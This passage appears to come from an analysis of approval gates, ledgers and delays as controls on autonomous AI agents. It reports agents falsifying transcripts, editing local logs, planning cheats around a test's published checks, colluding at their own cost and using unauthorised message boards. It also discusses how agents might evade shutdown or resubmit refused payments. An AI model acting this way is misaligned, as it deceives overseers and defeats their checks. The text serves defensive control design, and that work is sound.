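Self-sovereign agents are vulnerable because they need ordinary servers, and the owner of a server can switch it off. Running a large AI model on a ledger instead is impractical, because every computer that keeps the ledger would have to repeat the calculation. A hardware gate could also stop the chips, but finding every copy of the agent is difficult. Tomašev and colleagues say that stopping an agent reliably means tracking every process it has started and every task it has passed to others. They would also tie the identity of each agent, and of any agent it creates, to a verified legal owner. That could work in a market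 that admits only registered agents, but anyone can open an account on a public ledger.

Preventing an agent from getting around the gate is easier than correcting the problem afterwards. The organisation can make sure that the agent never holds the only key to an account and that its permissions expire unless somebody renews them. Opening new accounts and copying the agent's own software should require approval, just as large payments do.

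### Delay, evidence and cost

A gate may be worthwhile if it slows down a capable system, even if the system could eventually get past it. Suppose an organisation's monitors have a 20% chance each day of noticing that an agent is preparing something harmful. A five-day delay gives them a 67% chance of noticing before the agent acts, whereas they would have no time to notice if it acted at once.

In the Hugging Face incident, about two and a half days passed between the first message on the main board and the early hours of 11 July, when the attack began in earnest. A three-day hold on contact with outside companies would have covered that period. But a delay helps only if somebody is monitoring the agents and knows what to look for. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

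A refused request is also evidence that an agent may be misbehaving, but this helps only if somebody acts on it. Under the 3-of-5 rule with independent voters, a fraudulent payment has a 5.8% chance of approval. An agent that can resubmit it freely, to voters who judge it afresh each time, needs about 17 attempts on average. If the organisation suspends and investigates the agent after the first refusal, the agent gets only one attempt. With 40 requests a day and 0.9% of harmless ones refused, the organisation would investigate a false alarm about every three days, which seems manageable.

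The evidence has to be kept where the agent cannot alter it. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could have missed subtler ones. Some agents also realised that they could edit the logs on their own machines, and that these were not the authoritative record. METR saw no agent succeed in erasing past entries from the transcripts it reviewed, though it could not rule this out. This supports keeping a separate record, whether on a ledger or on a well-protected server.

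A public ledger has a disadvantage against a system that studies its overseers, because it may show the system every threshold, voter and past decision. The ExploitGym agents read the test's published paper and planned their cheating around the checks they thought it described. Tomašev and colleagues would withhold details of monitoring from agents for this reason. A permissioned ledger that the agent cannot read would partly avoid this problem.

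A gate also makes an irreversible act harder, because the system must corrupt several validators or find a flaw that nobody else has found. Deposits and reputations add less protection than they seem to. The earlier calculations assumed that each agent tries to avoid its own losses, but METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances in order to help the others. If one agent's sacrifice brought 700 others $1,000 each, the total gain of $700,000 would far exceed the $260,000 deposit in the earlier example.

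### Mistakes, misuse and resistance

A gate is most useful against an agent that makes honest mistakes. Such an agent doesn't look for unguarded routes or tailor its arguments to the validators, so a gate with a few gaps still catches most of its errors. The main dangers are tired reviewers and misleading summaries. Catching honest mistakes would probably be reason enough for the purchasing organisation to require three of five approvals for large payments.

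If the operator misuses the agent, it doesn't matter whether the agent cooperates with the gate. An operator who controls the servers can run a second agent outside the gate, appoint friendly validators or change the rules. The gate then constrains only actions that need another party's help, such as a bank transfer or the use of rented chips, and only if that party insists on independent approval. A shared ledger is more useful against this kind of misuse than against mistakes, because the operator can't secretly drop a rule that a bank and an auditor also control.

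How well a gate constrains a system that resists oversight depends heavily on the type of action. A gate is strongest when the action has only one route, and that route is slow, such as a large transfer that the bank will not make without three signatures. It offers much less protection against persuasion, or against code that the system runs on machines it already controls. Validators may catch the system in a lie if they can nearly follow its work, but this becomes less likely as models become more capable.

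The published tests provide little evidence about this last case. He and Yu wrote their own unsafe requests, and Irshad and colleagues used 13 prepared attacks. A more demanding test would give a leading AI model control of a simulated company, put $250,000 of play money behind the gate, and reward the model for getting the money out by any means. If the model succeeded, the organisation would learn of at least one gap. If it failed, Anderson's warning about attack exercises would still apply, and the next model might succeed.
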